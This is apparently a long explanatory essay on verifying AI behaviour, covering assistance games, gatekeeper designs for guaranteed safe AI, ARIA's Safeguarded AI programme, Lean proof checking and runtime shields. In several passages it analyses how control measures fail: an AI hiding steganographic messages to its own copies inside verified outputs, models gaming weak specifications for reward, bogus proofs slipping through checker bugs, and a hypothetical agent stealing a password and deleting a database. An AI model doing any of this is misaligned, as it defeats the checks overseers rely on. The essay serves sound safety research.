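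Spizzirri accepts much of this, agreeing that closed specifications are often adequate for tools with a bounded task and outside monitoring, and doesn't claim to prove that every possible fixed specification must fail. Spizzirri is concerned with autonomous systems whose abilities outgrow their rules, and wants these systems to have values that develop through continuing interaction with people. Spizzirri calls it an open question whether anyone can build such a system.

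### Leaving the goal uncertain

Stuart Russell's alternative is to build a system that doesn't know exactly what people want and has a reason to find out. In the formal version, called an *assistance game* or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and an AI system receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The system therefore does best by learning from what the human says and does. Its designers also hope that it will accept correction, since a human's objection is evidence about the shared reward.

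Suppose the payroll agent is considering deleting some old tests. With probability 1 − q the company would be glad to be rid of them, which is worth 10. With probability q it needs them for an audit, and deleting them is worth −100. Asking first costs 1, and if the company objects the agent leaves the tests alone. The expected values are:

delete at once: 10(1 − q) − 100q

ask first: 10(1 − q) − 1

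Asking is better than deleting at once whenever q is above 1%. At q = 5%, asking is worth 8.5 and deleting at once is worth 4.5. The agent asks because it is uncertain, so nobody had to write a rule about audits or about asking permission. At q = 0.1%, it is certain enough to delete the tests without asking.

But someone has to give the system a starting value for q or, in general, a *prior*, which is a probability for each reward function the human might have. If the prior gives the audit zero probability, the agent never asks. Later evidence can't correct this, because updating multiplies the probability by the weight of the evidence, which leaves it at zero. Spizzirri argues further that a prior over utility functions needs a justification that data about behaviour can't provide. Such a prior also assumes that people have a utility function, which Berlin's view denies, and an assistance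 game can't represent doubt about that assumption.

A prior can be wrong and still lead to the right answer, which is an advantage over a fixed goal. If it gives the true reward function some probability, good evidence can raise that probability over time. But the agent must also start with a model of how people's words and actions relate to what they want. If the model treats every "yes" as considered approval, and the manager clicks "yes" without reading, more evidence makes the agent more confident but no more accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Russell, note that many methods for learning rewards are highly sensitive to such assumptions, and that even unlimited data from most sources can't single out one reward function.

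They suggest combining the two approaches by verifying that a system in an assistance game benefits the human. The proof would then depend on the model of the human as well as the rest of the world model.

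## What would a proof about an AI system's behaviour guarantee?

Engineers who verify ordinary software usually prove something about its outputs, for instance that a payroll function never returns a negative amount, and they can do this without modelling the company that runs it. But most of the limits people want to place on an AI agent concern the effects of its outputs, such as whether an employee gets the right pay or whether the same payment leaves the account twice. Proving such a claim requires a world model, and the proof applies to the real world only as far as that model is accurate.

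Dalrymple and colleagues accept this condition and build on it in proposing a family of designs they call *guaranteed safe AI*. The paper's 17 authors include Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

### A world model, a specification, a verifier and a gate

Each design has three parts. The world model m takes the current state and the AI system's action, and returns what could happen next. The safety specification ψ gives a policy π a score between 0 and 1 relative to m, such as the probability that the policy keeps a rule. The verifier V computes or estimates this score and returns a range that it could lie in. The system passes if the whole range lies within the values that people have decided to permit:

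V(π, m) ⊆ permitted values

Suppose the payroll company requires a probability of at least 0.999 that every employee gets the right pay this month. If the verifier returns a range of 0.9995 to 1 for that probability, the agent passes. If the range is 0.95 to 1, the agent fails, even though the true probability may be 1, because the verifier hasn't ruled out values below 0.999. The developer therefore has to prove that the agent meets the requirement.

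Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and think strong guarantees start at level 8. The lower levels are kinds of testing, from improvised tests up to automated attacks that look inside the system for weak points. At level 8, the verifier can also calculate how much it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and may prove that this probability is zero relative to the world model. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read.

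They don't think testing alone can provide such a guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while road conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars.

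In a guaranteed safe design, the AI system proposes an output, and a *gatekeeper* releases it only if the verifier approves it. The gatekeeper inspects what goes through the system's channels, whereas older proposals for "boxing" an AI system restrict the channels themselves, for example by cutting its internet connection. It doesn't matter how the system was trained or whether anyone understands how it works, as long as its outputs come with proofs. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one.

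### What the system can still choose

The permitted values apply the rule that a system must be able to satisfy its specification completely. An agent that needs only a 99.9% chance of correct pay can stop once it reaches that level, because it has no reason to raise the chance further.

The pressure returns when the agent also has something to maximise. If it must stay above 99.9% and otherwise run the payroll as cheaply as possible, it has a reason to look for the cheapest plan the verifier will pass. That plan may well exploit a weakness in the specification or the world model.

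Even when an AI system has nothing to maximise, many outputs may pass verification, and the system picks one. If there are 1,024 equally acceptable versions of a program, its choice can carry 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The system could use those bits to send a message to another copy of itself. Hiding a message in innocent-looking material is called *steganography*, and a verifier that checks only whether the program is correct will not detect it.

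Some supporters of guaranteed safe AI would therefore also require a proof that the solution is unique. For example, a list of 500 different employee numbers has exactly one sorted version. If the gatekeeper accepts only that version, an AI system asked to sort the list can either give it or decline, so the system controls one bit of information.

Unlike sorting, most tasks have more than one correct answer. A payroll specification, for example, can be met by endlessly many programs. A tie-breaking rule such as "the shortest one, and the first in alphabetical order among equals" leaves only one, but somebody must then prove that nothing shorter works, which is usually much harder than proving that one program works. A weaker version of the proposal caps how much information the system's choice of answer can carry. Even if the cap is one bit per answer, a system that answers 1,000 questions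 controls 1,000 bits. A unique answer can also do harm if the specification is badly written.

### Where the world model would come from

Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, but it need not describe anything else. Where possible, it should err on the side of including too much.

Engineers can write the model by hand for a controlled setting, as they already do for aircraft controllers. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the model as a program that people can read, or that a learning system could infer it from data. The most ambitious option is to prove that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues rank such a model above one that experts have audited, and a trained simulator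 that nobody can inspect near the bottom. One system can combine these approaches, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its users.

How hard it is to build a world model with formal guarantees depends on the domain, and for most domains nobody has built one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such models as a priority and describes them as still challenging to construct. It adds that guarantees could cover only some modules of a system, which would reduce how much people have to control by hand.

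### How errors add up

Suppose someone has proved that a policy keeps a rule for n steps in the world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this case:

P(the rule holds for n steps in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

The model gets the first step right with probability at least 1 − ε, the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on. As long as it gets every step right, the proof covers the real history.

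| Steps | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 90.5% |

If errors are independent, a model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step has little more than a one-in-three chance of getting all of 1,000 steps right. An agent that works for hours can easily take 1,000 steps.

These are minimums, and the real probability may be much higher, because Maria probably still gets her pay if the model wrongly predicts how busy a server will be. The multiplication also assumes that ε is the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, and the errors could fall in any pattern, the guarantee over n steps is 1 − nε, which is zero at 1,000 steps for ε = 0.001.

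The harder problem is knowing ε. The company could compare the model's predictions with what happens on ordinary working days, but a strong AI system doesn't propose ordinary plans. If it searches a million plans for one that passes, it may find some that are safe and some that only look safe because the model is wrong about them. If the system does better with the second kind, it will tend to pick them, which is another case of Goodhart's law, with the world model as the proxy. The error rate on its chosen plans can therefore be far higher than the measured rate.

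In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) argues that accurate predictions do not establish safety, because mistakes can also enter through what the system observes and remembers, how it evaluates plans and how it carries them out. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which systems learn simplified models with a measurable error, and proposes that agents keep refining such a model and verifying against it. That would give ε a basis in measurement, though the measurement would still have to cover the plans the agent searches for.

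Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and then verifying it again or shutting it down. Ten periods of 100 steps carry the same total risk as one of 1,000 if nobody changes anything in between. The pauses help if people use them to compare the model's predictions with what happened and correct the model. A monitor can also make this comparison while the system runs, and switch control to a backup when the predictions start to fail.

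The proof's guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate. Some critics ask why anyone with a guarantee would need a monitor, and the reason is that the monitor checks whether this condition is met. But a guarantee with this condition makes "guaranteed safe" a misleading name for what the proof provides.

### Several theories at once

A single learned model often makes confident but wrong predictions in new situations. Bengio's approach, which Dalrymple and colleagues outline, is to keep many theories of how the world works and give each theory T a probability P(T | D) based on the data so far, D. Calculating these probabilities exactly takes too much computing power, so he would train a neural network to sample theories roughly in proportion to their probabilities. More training should bring the samples closer to the right proportions.

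Suppose the payroll agent proposes deleting a table of old records, and there are three theories about who uses it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the records | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Staff occasionally look something up | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| The yearly audit needs them | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The average chance of harm is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0144, or about 1.4%. But if the third theory is true, the chance is 90%, so a gatekeeper that uses only the average can badly underestimate the danger.

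Some algebra shows how wrong. Let T* be the true theory. Its term is part of the average, and none of the other terms is negative, so

P(harm | T*) ≤ average chance of harm / P(T* | D)

If the company assumes that the true theory has a probability of at least 10%, and wants the real chance of harm to be below 1%, it should block every action with an average chance of harm above 0.1%, which includes the deletion. A more cautious gatekeeper could instead block any action that looks dangerous under any theory above some minimum probability, but it would also block more good plans.

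The bound depends entirely on the probability of the true theory. If that probability is 1%, as it is for the audit theory here, the bound is 144%, which excludes nothing. If the true theory isn't among the candidates, there is no bound. More data helps only if it distinguishes between the theories. For example, a year of logs that stops just before the audit fits the first and third theories about equally well.

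### Overstating what could happen

When people can't estimate the probability of what will happen in some part of the world, the world model can list the possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour. For example, a payroll clerk might approve a request, refuse it or never reply, so a plan passes only if it is safe in all three cases.

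Such a model is *sound* if it includes everything that can happen, even if it also includes much that never will. A model in which the server room stays below 40 degrees is sound if the real temperature never reaches 40, even if the model can't predict whether the room will be at 19 degrees or 24. A proof needs limits on what will happen and often doesn't need a forecast, which answers the common complaint that the world is too chaotic to predict.

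A wider model, meaning one that allows for more possible events, lets the gatekeeper approve fewer plans. If the clerk might type anything into the payroll database, no plan can guarantee correct pay, so the gatekeeper blocks every plan. Designers have to make the model wide enough to be true but narrow enough that at least one useful plan passes, and for a given task no such model may exist.

They can make it easier by asking for less. In a *reach-avoid problem*, the system has to reach one of a set of goal states and keep out of a set of forbidden states until it gets there:

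(¬forbidden) until goal

The payroll agent, for instance, must complete the pay run without overdrawing the account at any point. This way, people only have to specify which states are forbidden for this task, rather than define safety in general.

A fallback controller reduces the work further. Suppose an AI system controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank and can add up to 10 litres a minute. A simple backup valve can cut off the flow, but it takes a minute to close, during which up to 10 more litres may enter. If the tank holds 80 litres, the gatekeeper can let the AI system act for another minute, because the tank will hold at most 90 litres after that minute and 100 by the time the valve closes. At 85 litres, the same delay could bring the tank to 105, so the backup takes over at once.

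If we can show each minute that the backup could still prevent an overflow after the AI system's next action, the tank never overflows. Nobody has to predict what the system will do over the next year. But this requires a safe state that the backup can reach. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so a car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe stop. Once the payroll agent has sent wages to the wrong accounts, there may be no safe state to go back to.

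### Can anyone model the physical world?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, first objects to proofs about the AI models themselves, because even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Verification would be easier if it treated the model's rounded arithmetic as exact, but the conclusions would be worthless.

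This doesn't rule out a gatekeeper, which checks outputs and doesn't need to analyse the parameters. Hatfield-Dodds replies that the world model only moves the problem, because somebody has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and critics can dispute them. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a good enough model. They also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI system that could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would need to predict the world well.

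This second argument is weaker than it looks because a proof has to cover every path the specification applies to. A plan needs correct predictions only along its own path, and its author can adjust as events unfold. The AI system's predictions might also be spread across a neural network that nobody can read, in which case an auditor couldn't use them.

The two sides have argued most about DNA synthesis machines, which make genetic material to order. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that such a machine should have to verify formally that what it makes is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists still can't identify much of the genetic material they find in people. Other critics add that predicting a new virus's effects would mean simulating a human body for years, and nobody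 could collect the starting data for that. By comparison, researchers at the University of Illinois in 2022 simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterial cell.

Supporters reply that they don't need to simulate a body, because a virus has to enter human cells to infect anyone. A checker could compare each protein that a sequence codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and refuse the order if any pair might let the virus in. This check deliberately overestimates the danger, so it would also block some useful gene therapies.

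This is a much smaller problem, and it's the supporters' best answer. But the checker still has to predict how two proteins interact without ever missing a dangerous pair, and it proves only that the sequence can't enter human cells by the routes in the model. The sequence could do harm in other ways, for example by coding for a poison. "Does not infect human cells by a known route" is a useful guarantee, but it is a proxy for the original rule, "safe for humans".

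Engineering gives some support to both sides. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. An AI system that designs bridges could prove that a design follows the engineers' rules. But those rules come from experience and include generous safety margins, so the proof would not guarantee that the bridge will stand. Similarly, engineers used formal verification to check the Perseverance rover's onboard software before it landed on Mars in 2021, but nobody proved that the rover would land.

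Bridges also differ from AI systems in one important way. A river doesn't search for the load that the engineers forgot.

### Rice's theorem

A more general objection comes from *Rice's theorem* in the theory of computation. The theorem is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless every program has that property or none does.

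No checker can decide, for every program, whether running it ever edits the test files. Suppose one could. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q in isolation and then edits a test file, which it would do only if Q finishes. Running the checker on the new program would therefore show whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every Q.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can decide, for every program, whether it is safe, but a gatekeeper doesn't need one. The gatekeeper can refuse any program that arrives without a valid proof of safety, including some that are safe. Developers then have to write programs whose safety can be proved, as Omohundro has argued they should. The theorem implies only that it will always turn away some safe programs, which is no obstacle if enough useful ones get through.

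In practice, proving even fairly simple properties of software takes scarce specialists a long time. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to train an AI system that works only with a theorem prover and a library of mathematics, so that it becomes an expert at proofs without learning much about the outside world.

### The people in the model

The objection about human psychology is more serious. Many of the harms people worry about involve an AI system influencing someone, for example by talking a manager into approving a payment. Critics ask how anyone could model human psychology soundly, or write a specification that forbids a system from exploiting it.

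Listing what people might do, without probabilities, doesn't solve this. A list that allows the manager to do anything is certainly sound, but it includes wiring the money to a stranger, so no plan passes. If the list leaves this out because no sensible manager would do it, a persuasive enough agent can make the model false by talking the manager into it. The model has to include what a person could be talked into, and nobody knows how to write that down.

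Supporters largely concede this. They don't expect to build safe chatbots this way, because natural language is too open, and they think the approach best suits domains with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Dalrymple and colleagues had considered a wider range of uses, including an agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments, and another that designs interventions in the climate.

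Some critics complain that advocates cite powerful general AI when arguing that guarantees are necessary, but closed and well-understood domains when arguing that they are feasible. The complaint is fair, because a proof about a power grid controller doesn't bound a general agent that sends emails. Narrow proofs can still be useful, and supporters argue that many narrow applications could together secure a good deal of critical infrastructure.

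A gatekeeper restrains only the systems that people put behind it, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people would accept the restriction. He expects machine learning to keep beating hand-written software at the tasks it does best, so a developer who insists on proofs may lose out to one who doesn't. He also thinks it's hard to keep an AI system limited to answering questions, because somebody will turn it into an agent by asking it which action to take next and writing a loop that carries out each answer.

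### How ARIA's programme changed

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that David Dalrymple designed and first directed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

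Shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped its competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). He had come to think that the agency would more likely than not choose nobody, because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway.

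Dalrymple instead wanted to extend the programme's toolkit for writing and checking proofs to software, hardware and multi-agent systems. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to rely on dedicated wires but now often send their signals over the internet, which exposes them to attack.

By May 2026 Nora Ammann had become programme director. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised statement of the programme's aims, reports that £18 million originally meant for fine-tuning AI models had gone to the toolkit. It also drops the political aim, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely". The programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

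The new plan is easier to achieve, but its purpose is different. Instead of putting powerful AI systems behind a gate, it uses AI systems to produce software that people can trust without trusting its author. A verified firewall limits what an agent can do to a water system, whatever the agent is trying to achieve, but it does not restrict the rest of the agent's behaviour.

Critics had asked for a working demonstration before they would believe in the larger programme. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American military project, as evidence that verified software holds up in practice. Its verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. Proofs for larger systems have usually taken far too much labour, and the programme depends on AI greatly reducing that labour. Ammann says it is still unclear how reliable AI systems must be for this to work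 and how quickly the methods can spread beyond cybersecurity.

She also expects that people will still have to trust mainly the specifications and assumptions, and will need to audit them carefully. Anyone who relies on a proof needs a good reason to believe that it describes the machine they are using.

Software is a sensible place to start because the gap between model and reality is smaller there. A program's code already describes exactly what the machine should do, so nobody has to model human behaviour or biology. There is still a gap, however. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had left out.

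## When a proof checker can judge the result, is specifying the result enough?

Mathematical theorems are about abstract objects, so proving one doesn't require a world model, and a small program can check the proof regardless of how it was found. Software is almost as favourable a case when people care only about the value a program returns. If specifying the result is ever enough, it should be enough in these two cases.

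### What Lean checks

A *proof assistant* is software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checking every step. Lean, the one behind most of the results below, is also a programming language, so one file can hold both a program and a proof about it. Users usually call *tactics*, small programs that search for the steps of a proof, instead of writing out the whole proof themselves. As Lean's language reference explains, each tactic produces a complete proof term, and a small component called the kernel only checks these terms. If the kernel works, neither a faulty tactic nor a language model that guesses can get a false theorem accepted.

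An outcome goal therefore works here even when nobody knows how to achieve it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more, including a 1931 conjecture that it disproved. Mathematicians haven't yet worked through these arguments, but they can already be confident that the proofs are correct. MONA would have needed an overseer who could judge each step towards a proof that nobody had found.

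According to Lean's reference, though, acceptance means only that the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. A reader still has to check all of these. Suppose the theorem is "this function returns the correct pay for every employee". If the file defines "correct pay" as whatever the function returns, the theorem is true even when the pay is wrong. If the file declares the theorem as an axiom, the proof can cite that axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which lets an unfinished proof compile by assuming the missing part.

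A careful checker therefore permits only Lean's three standard axioms. This also excludes the fast tactic native_decide. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) explains that using native_decide requires trusting the whole compiler as well as the kernel.

The proof checker may also contain mistakes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The bug made a very short, bogus proof of the theorem appear with the check marks that normally indicate success, whereas Anthropic's real formal proof takes 13 million lines.

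A second kernel guards against errors that only the first contains. Lean (2026) lists independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents the one written in Lean, which can check all of Lean's mathematical library but runs 20% to 50% slower than the original kernel. Its developers have also proved parts of it correct.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

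Suppose the payroll company wants a function that sorts a list of payments, and its specification says only that the output must be in order:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The proof is trivial, and the kernel rightly accepts it. The company can add requirements, but some natural ones still allow a wrong answer. Here the input is [3, 1, 3].

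| Requirements | A permitted output |
|---|---|
| In order | [ ] |
| In order, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, same length, same set of values | [1, 1, 3] |
| In order, every value as often as in the input | [1, 3, 3] |

The last row adds the requirement

for every value v, count(v, output) = count(v, input)

and now each list of numbers has exactly one permitted output. Any function that passes really does sort, and the company doesn't need to read its code to know this.

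A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. The company might mean "if the list is not empty, its first item is the smallest" but write "the list is not empty and its first item is the smallest". No function can satisfy that when the input is empty. Contradictory assumptions instead let every function pass. A theorem that covers only lists with both three items and no items covers no lists at all, so it holds for any function.

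### Writing programs that provably meet a specification

In *vericoding*, a language model receives a formal specification and writes a program with a proof that the program meets the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and Lean, and tested nine models. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean requires an explicit proof.

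| Language | Tasks | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The Lean row leaves out 4,006 tasks whose specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. Models mostly had five attempts at each task, and the tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines.

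The problems also differed partly between languages, which makes the rows hard to compare. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. The languages ranked in the same order, with success rates of 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

Scores like these go out of date quickly. In June 2024, the best single model succeeded on 68% of 782 existing Dafny programs that lacked only the hints the solver needs. A little over a year later, the best single model in tests by Bursuc and colleagues succeeded on 89%.

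### Writing the specification

Somebody has to write the specification first. Three benchmarks test whether a model can do it from a description in ordinary language.

*VERINA* (2025) has 189 tasks and scores the code, the specification and the proof separately. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites an announcement in which the company Harmonic claims 96.8% for its own system, Aristotle.

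*VeriContest* (2026) uses 1,006 problems from programming competitions. The strongest model tested wrote correct code for 97.51% of them, correct specifications for 57.16% and complete proofs for 13.82%, and produced all three together for 6.76%. The proof figure may already be out of date, since *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) followed within months. The benchmark grades specifications mainly by running them against test suites, which are also a proxy for the intended behavior.

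*CLEVER* (2025) is stricter. For each of its 161 problems, a model writes a specification and must prove it equivalent to a hidden, human-written specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the hidden specification. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one problem.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tried again with three newer agents and more time, and the best completed 59. They also concluded that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 15 of the 80, the mistake was writing "and" where "if … then" belonged, as in the sorting example. Another 13 problems had descriptions that allowed a second sensible reading.

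The best agent succeeded on 151 of 157 problems, or 96%, if we accept any sensible reading and exclude the four problems that nobody could complete. That figure relies on the agent's own judgement of which specifications were sensible, although the researchers inspected its work. Writing a short specification is no longer the obstacle it was for these agents, at least for single functions.

The proofs exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. On 34 of the faulty problems, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program and proved that it met the specification, so people who saw only the successful proof would have had no warning that the specification was wrong.

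### Accepted proofs that miss the point

In November 2025, the AI system Aristotle proved a formal statement of Erdős's problem 124 without human help. When Nguyễn (2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*) asked in a Lean discussion forum whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that the statement was weaker than the problem Erdős intended, and that nobody had noticed the error until Aristotle found an easy proof.

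Ammanamanchi and her or his colleagues' audit shows how common such errors are.

Automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all, found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, including false theorems, contradictory assumptions and unsound axioms. Some versions overlap, so the count may include the same defect more than once.

Many other warnings concerned Lean's arithmetic. For the counting numbers, Lean defines both 2 − 3 and 2/0 as 0. If a payroll specification used counting numbers and set an employee's balance to pay minus deductions, anyone who owed the company money would have a balance of zero.

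Faults in the software also let bad proofs through. Before version 4.20.0, a tactic called "apply?" could report success without a proper kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three of the proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2's developers depended on this bug.

Training can make a model seek out weak specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model whose reward came from a verifier.

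When a specification was too weak, the model returned a constant or a program that did nothing. When the specification contained a helper function that already computed the answer, such as the area of a farm, the model just called that function. The verifier worked correctly in both cases.

Models don't always behave this way. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on 303 logic problems and found no systematic gaming when one model both translated the problem into Lean and proved the result. Splitting the two jobs into separate stages changed where unfaithful translations occurred but didn't eliminate them. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. In most of these cases, the models had solved the flawed specification as written without exploiting its flaws.

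A proof can also be right about a program without covering the software it runs on. An AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing the rewritten library with a flood of unusual inputs, which exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. The post, as quoted by jmason.ie (2026), reports no memory errors in the application's own code across 105 million runs. That is strong evidence for verified software within the limits of the proof. The theorem itself also has a gap, because a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it.

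### Comparing a specification with what people meant

Altered statements and added axioms are the easiest tricks to stop. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) describes a simple safeguard that takes only the proof from the model's answer and attaches it to the original statement. Comparator, the checker that Adamczewski and Bloom used, goes further by requiring the statement and every definition behind it to match a trusted copy, rejecting extra axioms, and running the whole proof through the kernel again.

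None of this helps if the trusted copy is wrong. For 18 of the Erdős conjectures, an AI pipeline wrote the Lean statement, and Bloom read each one to confirm that it matched the original problem. Programs can do part of this work by testing a specification on examples. A sorting specification, for instance, must accept [1, 3, 3] and reject the empty list. Sosso and colleagues also suggest requiring at least one program that provably meets the specification, which catches specifications that no program can meet.

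Language models can also review specifications, but they raise many false alarms, so a person still has to check each warning. On 92 problems chosen partly for their known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

*Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports a test of what these methods miss, in which researchers planted errors in proofs about a game. Lean and a separate audit caught all 12 invalid proofs and all six empty theorems. They missed the errors in the game's rules and the theorems about the wrong goal, because those proofs were valid and meaningful. Only someone who knew the game and the intended goal could have caught them.

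### The proof and the work behind it

Suppose the company gets the sorting specification right and asks two agents for a program with a proof. One agent works overnight on its own machine. The other copies a colleague's password, rents 500 servers on the company's card and deletes a database to make room. Both submit the same file, so the kernel accepts both submissions.

The proof checker limits which file the company accepts, but not what the agent does while producing it. Meeting this goal is much harder to fake than meeting "make the tests pass", but it is still a goal about the outcome.

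Adding conditions on the agent's conduct to the theorem doesn't solve this, because axioms can't establish whether the agent used a colleague's password. The company would still need a trustworthy log of what the agent did.

Adamczewski and Bloom therefore limited the agents' conduct separately. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment on a computer, with no network access and an offline collection of mathematical papers. Each attempt also had a $300 spending limit, but OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the software calculated spending at an older model's rates. Attempts that reached the limit had really cost $545 to $572. The researchers left one valid disproof out of the benchmark score because it had cost $405, which they couldn't have learned from the proof itself.

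Submitting a proof can itself be harmful, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles, and that code could try to change the checker's verdict. The checking tool Comparator compiles each submission in a sandbox that restricts what the submission can write, and computes the verdict outside the sandbox.

For an agent in a well-sealed container, with no accounts or private data to misuse, judging the result may be nearly enough. Harder problems weaken that case because they reward agents with more resources. GPT-6 Astra's five resolutions cost more than $220,000 in computing across all attempts, and it reached two of them in only one of three tries. Since an agent that can't fake a proof has to find a real one, a stricter checker could even give it more reason to seek computing power.

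## Can rules enforced while an agent runs keep it within bounds?

Software that sits between an agent and its tools checks each action before it takes effect. It can stop an agent from copying a colleague's password while writing a program, which a proof about the finished program can't do. The check doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so the result for a given action is the same whether the agent has misunderstood its task or is trying to cheat.

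Runtime enforcement is older than language-model agents, and the early version had a stronger mathematical basis than most of the tools people now build for these agents.

### Building a shield

A *shield* is a component that blocks or replaces any action that would break a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute one from a rule and a rough model of the agent's surroundings. The shield is meant to interfere only when necessary for safety, leaving the learning system otherwise free to choose its actions.

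Suppose the payroll agent prepares a payment file each month, and the company insists that the bank never pays out a file the manager hasn't approved. In temporal logic, the rule is

□(pay → approved)

The first step is to turn this formula into an *automaton*, a small machine that reads the run one event at a time and stores only what it needs to check the rule. This one has three states: "not approved", "approved" and "broken". If the bank pays before approval, the automaton enters "broken" and stays there.

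The next step is to combine the automaton with a model of the surroundings. Here the model only has to record whether the file is still at the company or already at the bank, which may pay at any moment. The manager locks a file when approving it, so nothing can go wrong afterwards, and the combination has only four states.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Draft (at the company, not approved) | edit | Draft |
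| Draft | ask for approval | Draft or Approved |
| Draft | upload to the bank | Queued |
| Queued (at the bank, not approved) | recall | Draft or Broken |
| Queued | ask for approval | Queued, Approved or Broken |
| Approved | upload to the bank | Approved |
| Broken (paid without approval) | any | Broken |

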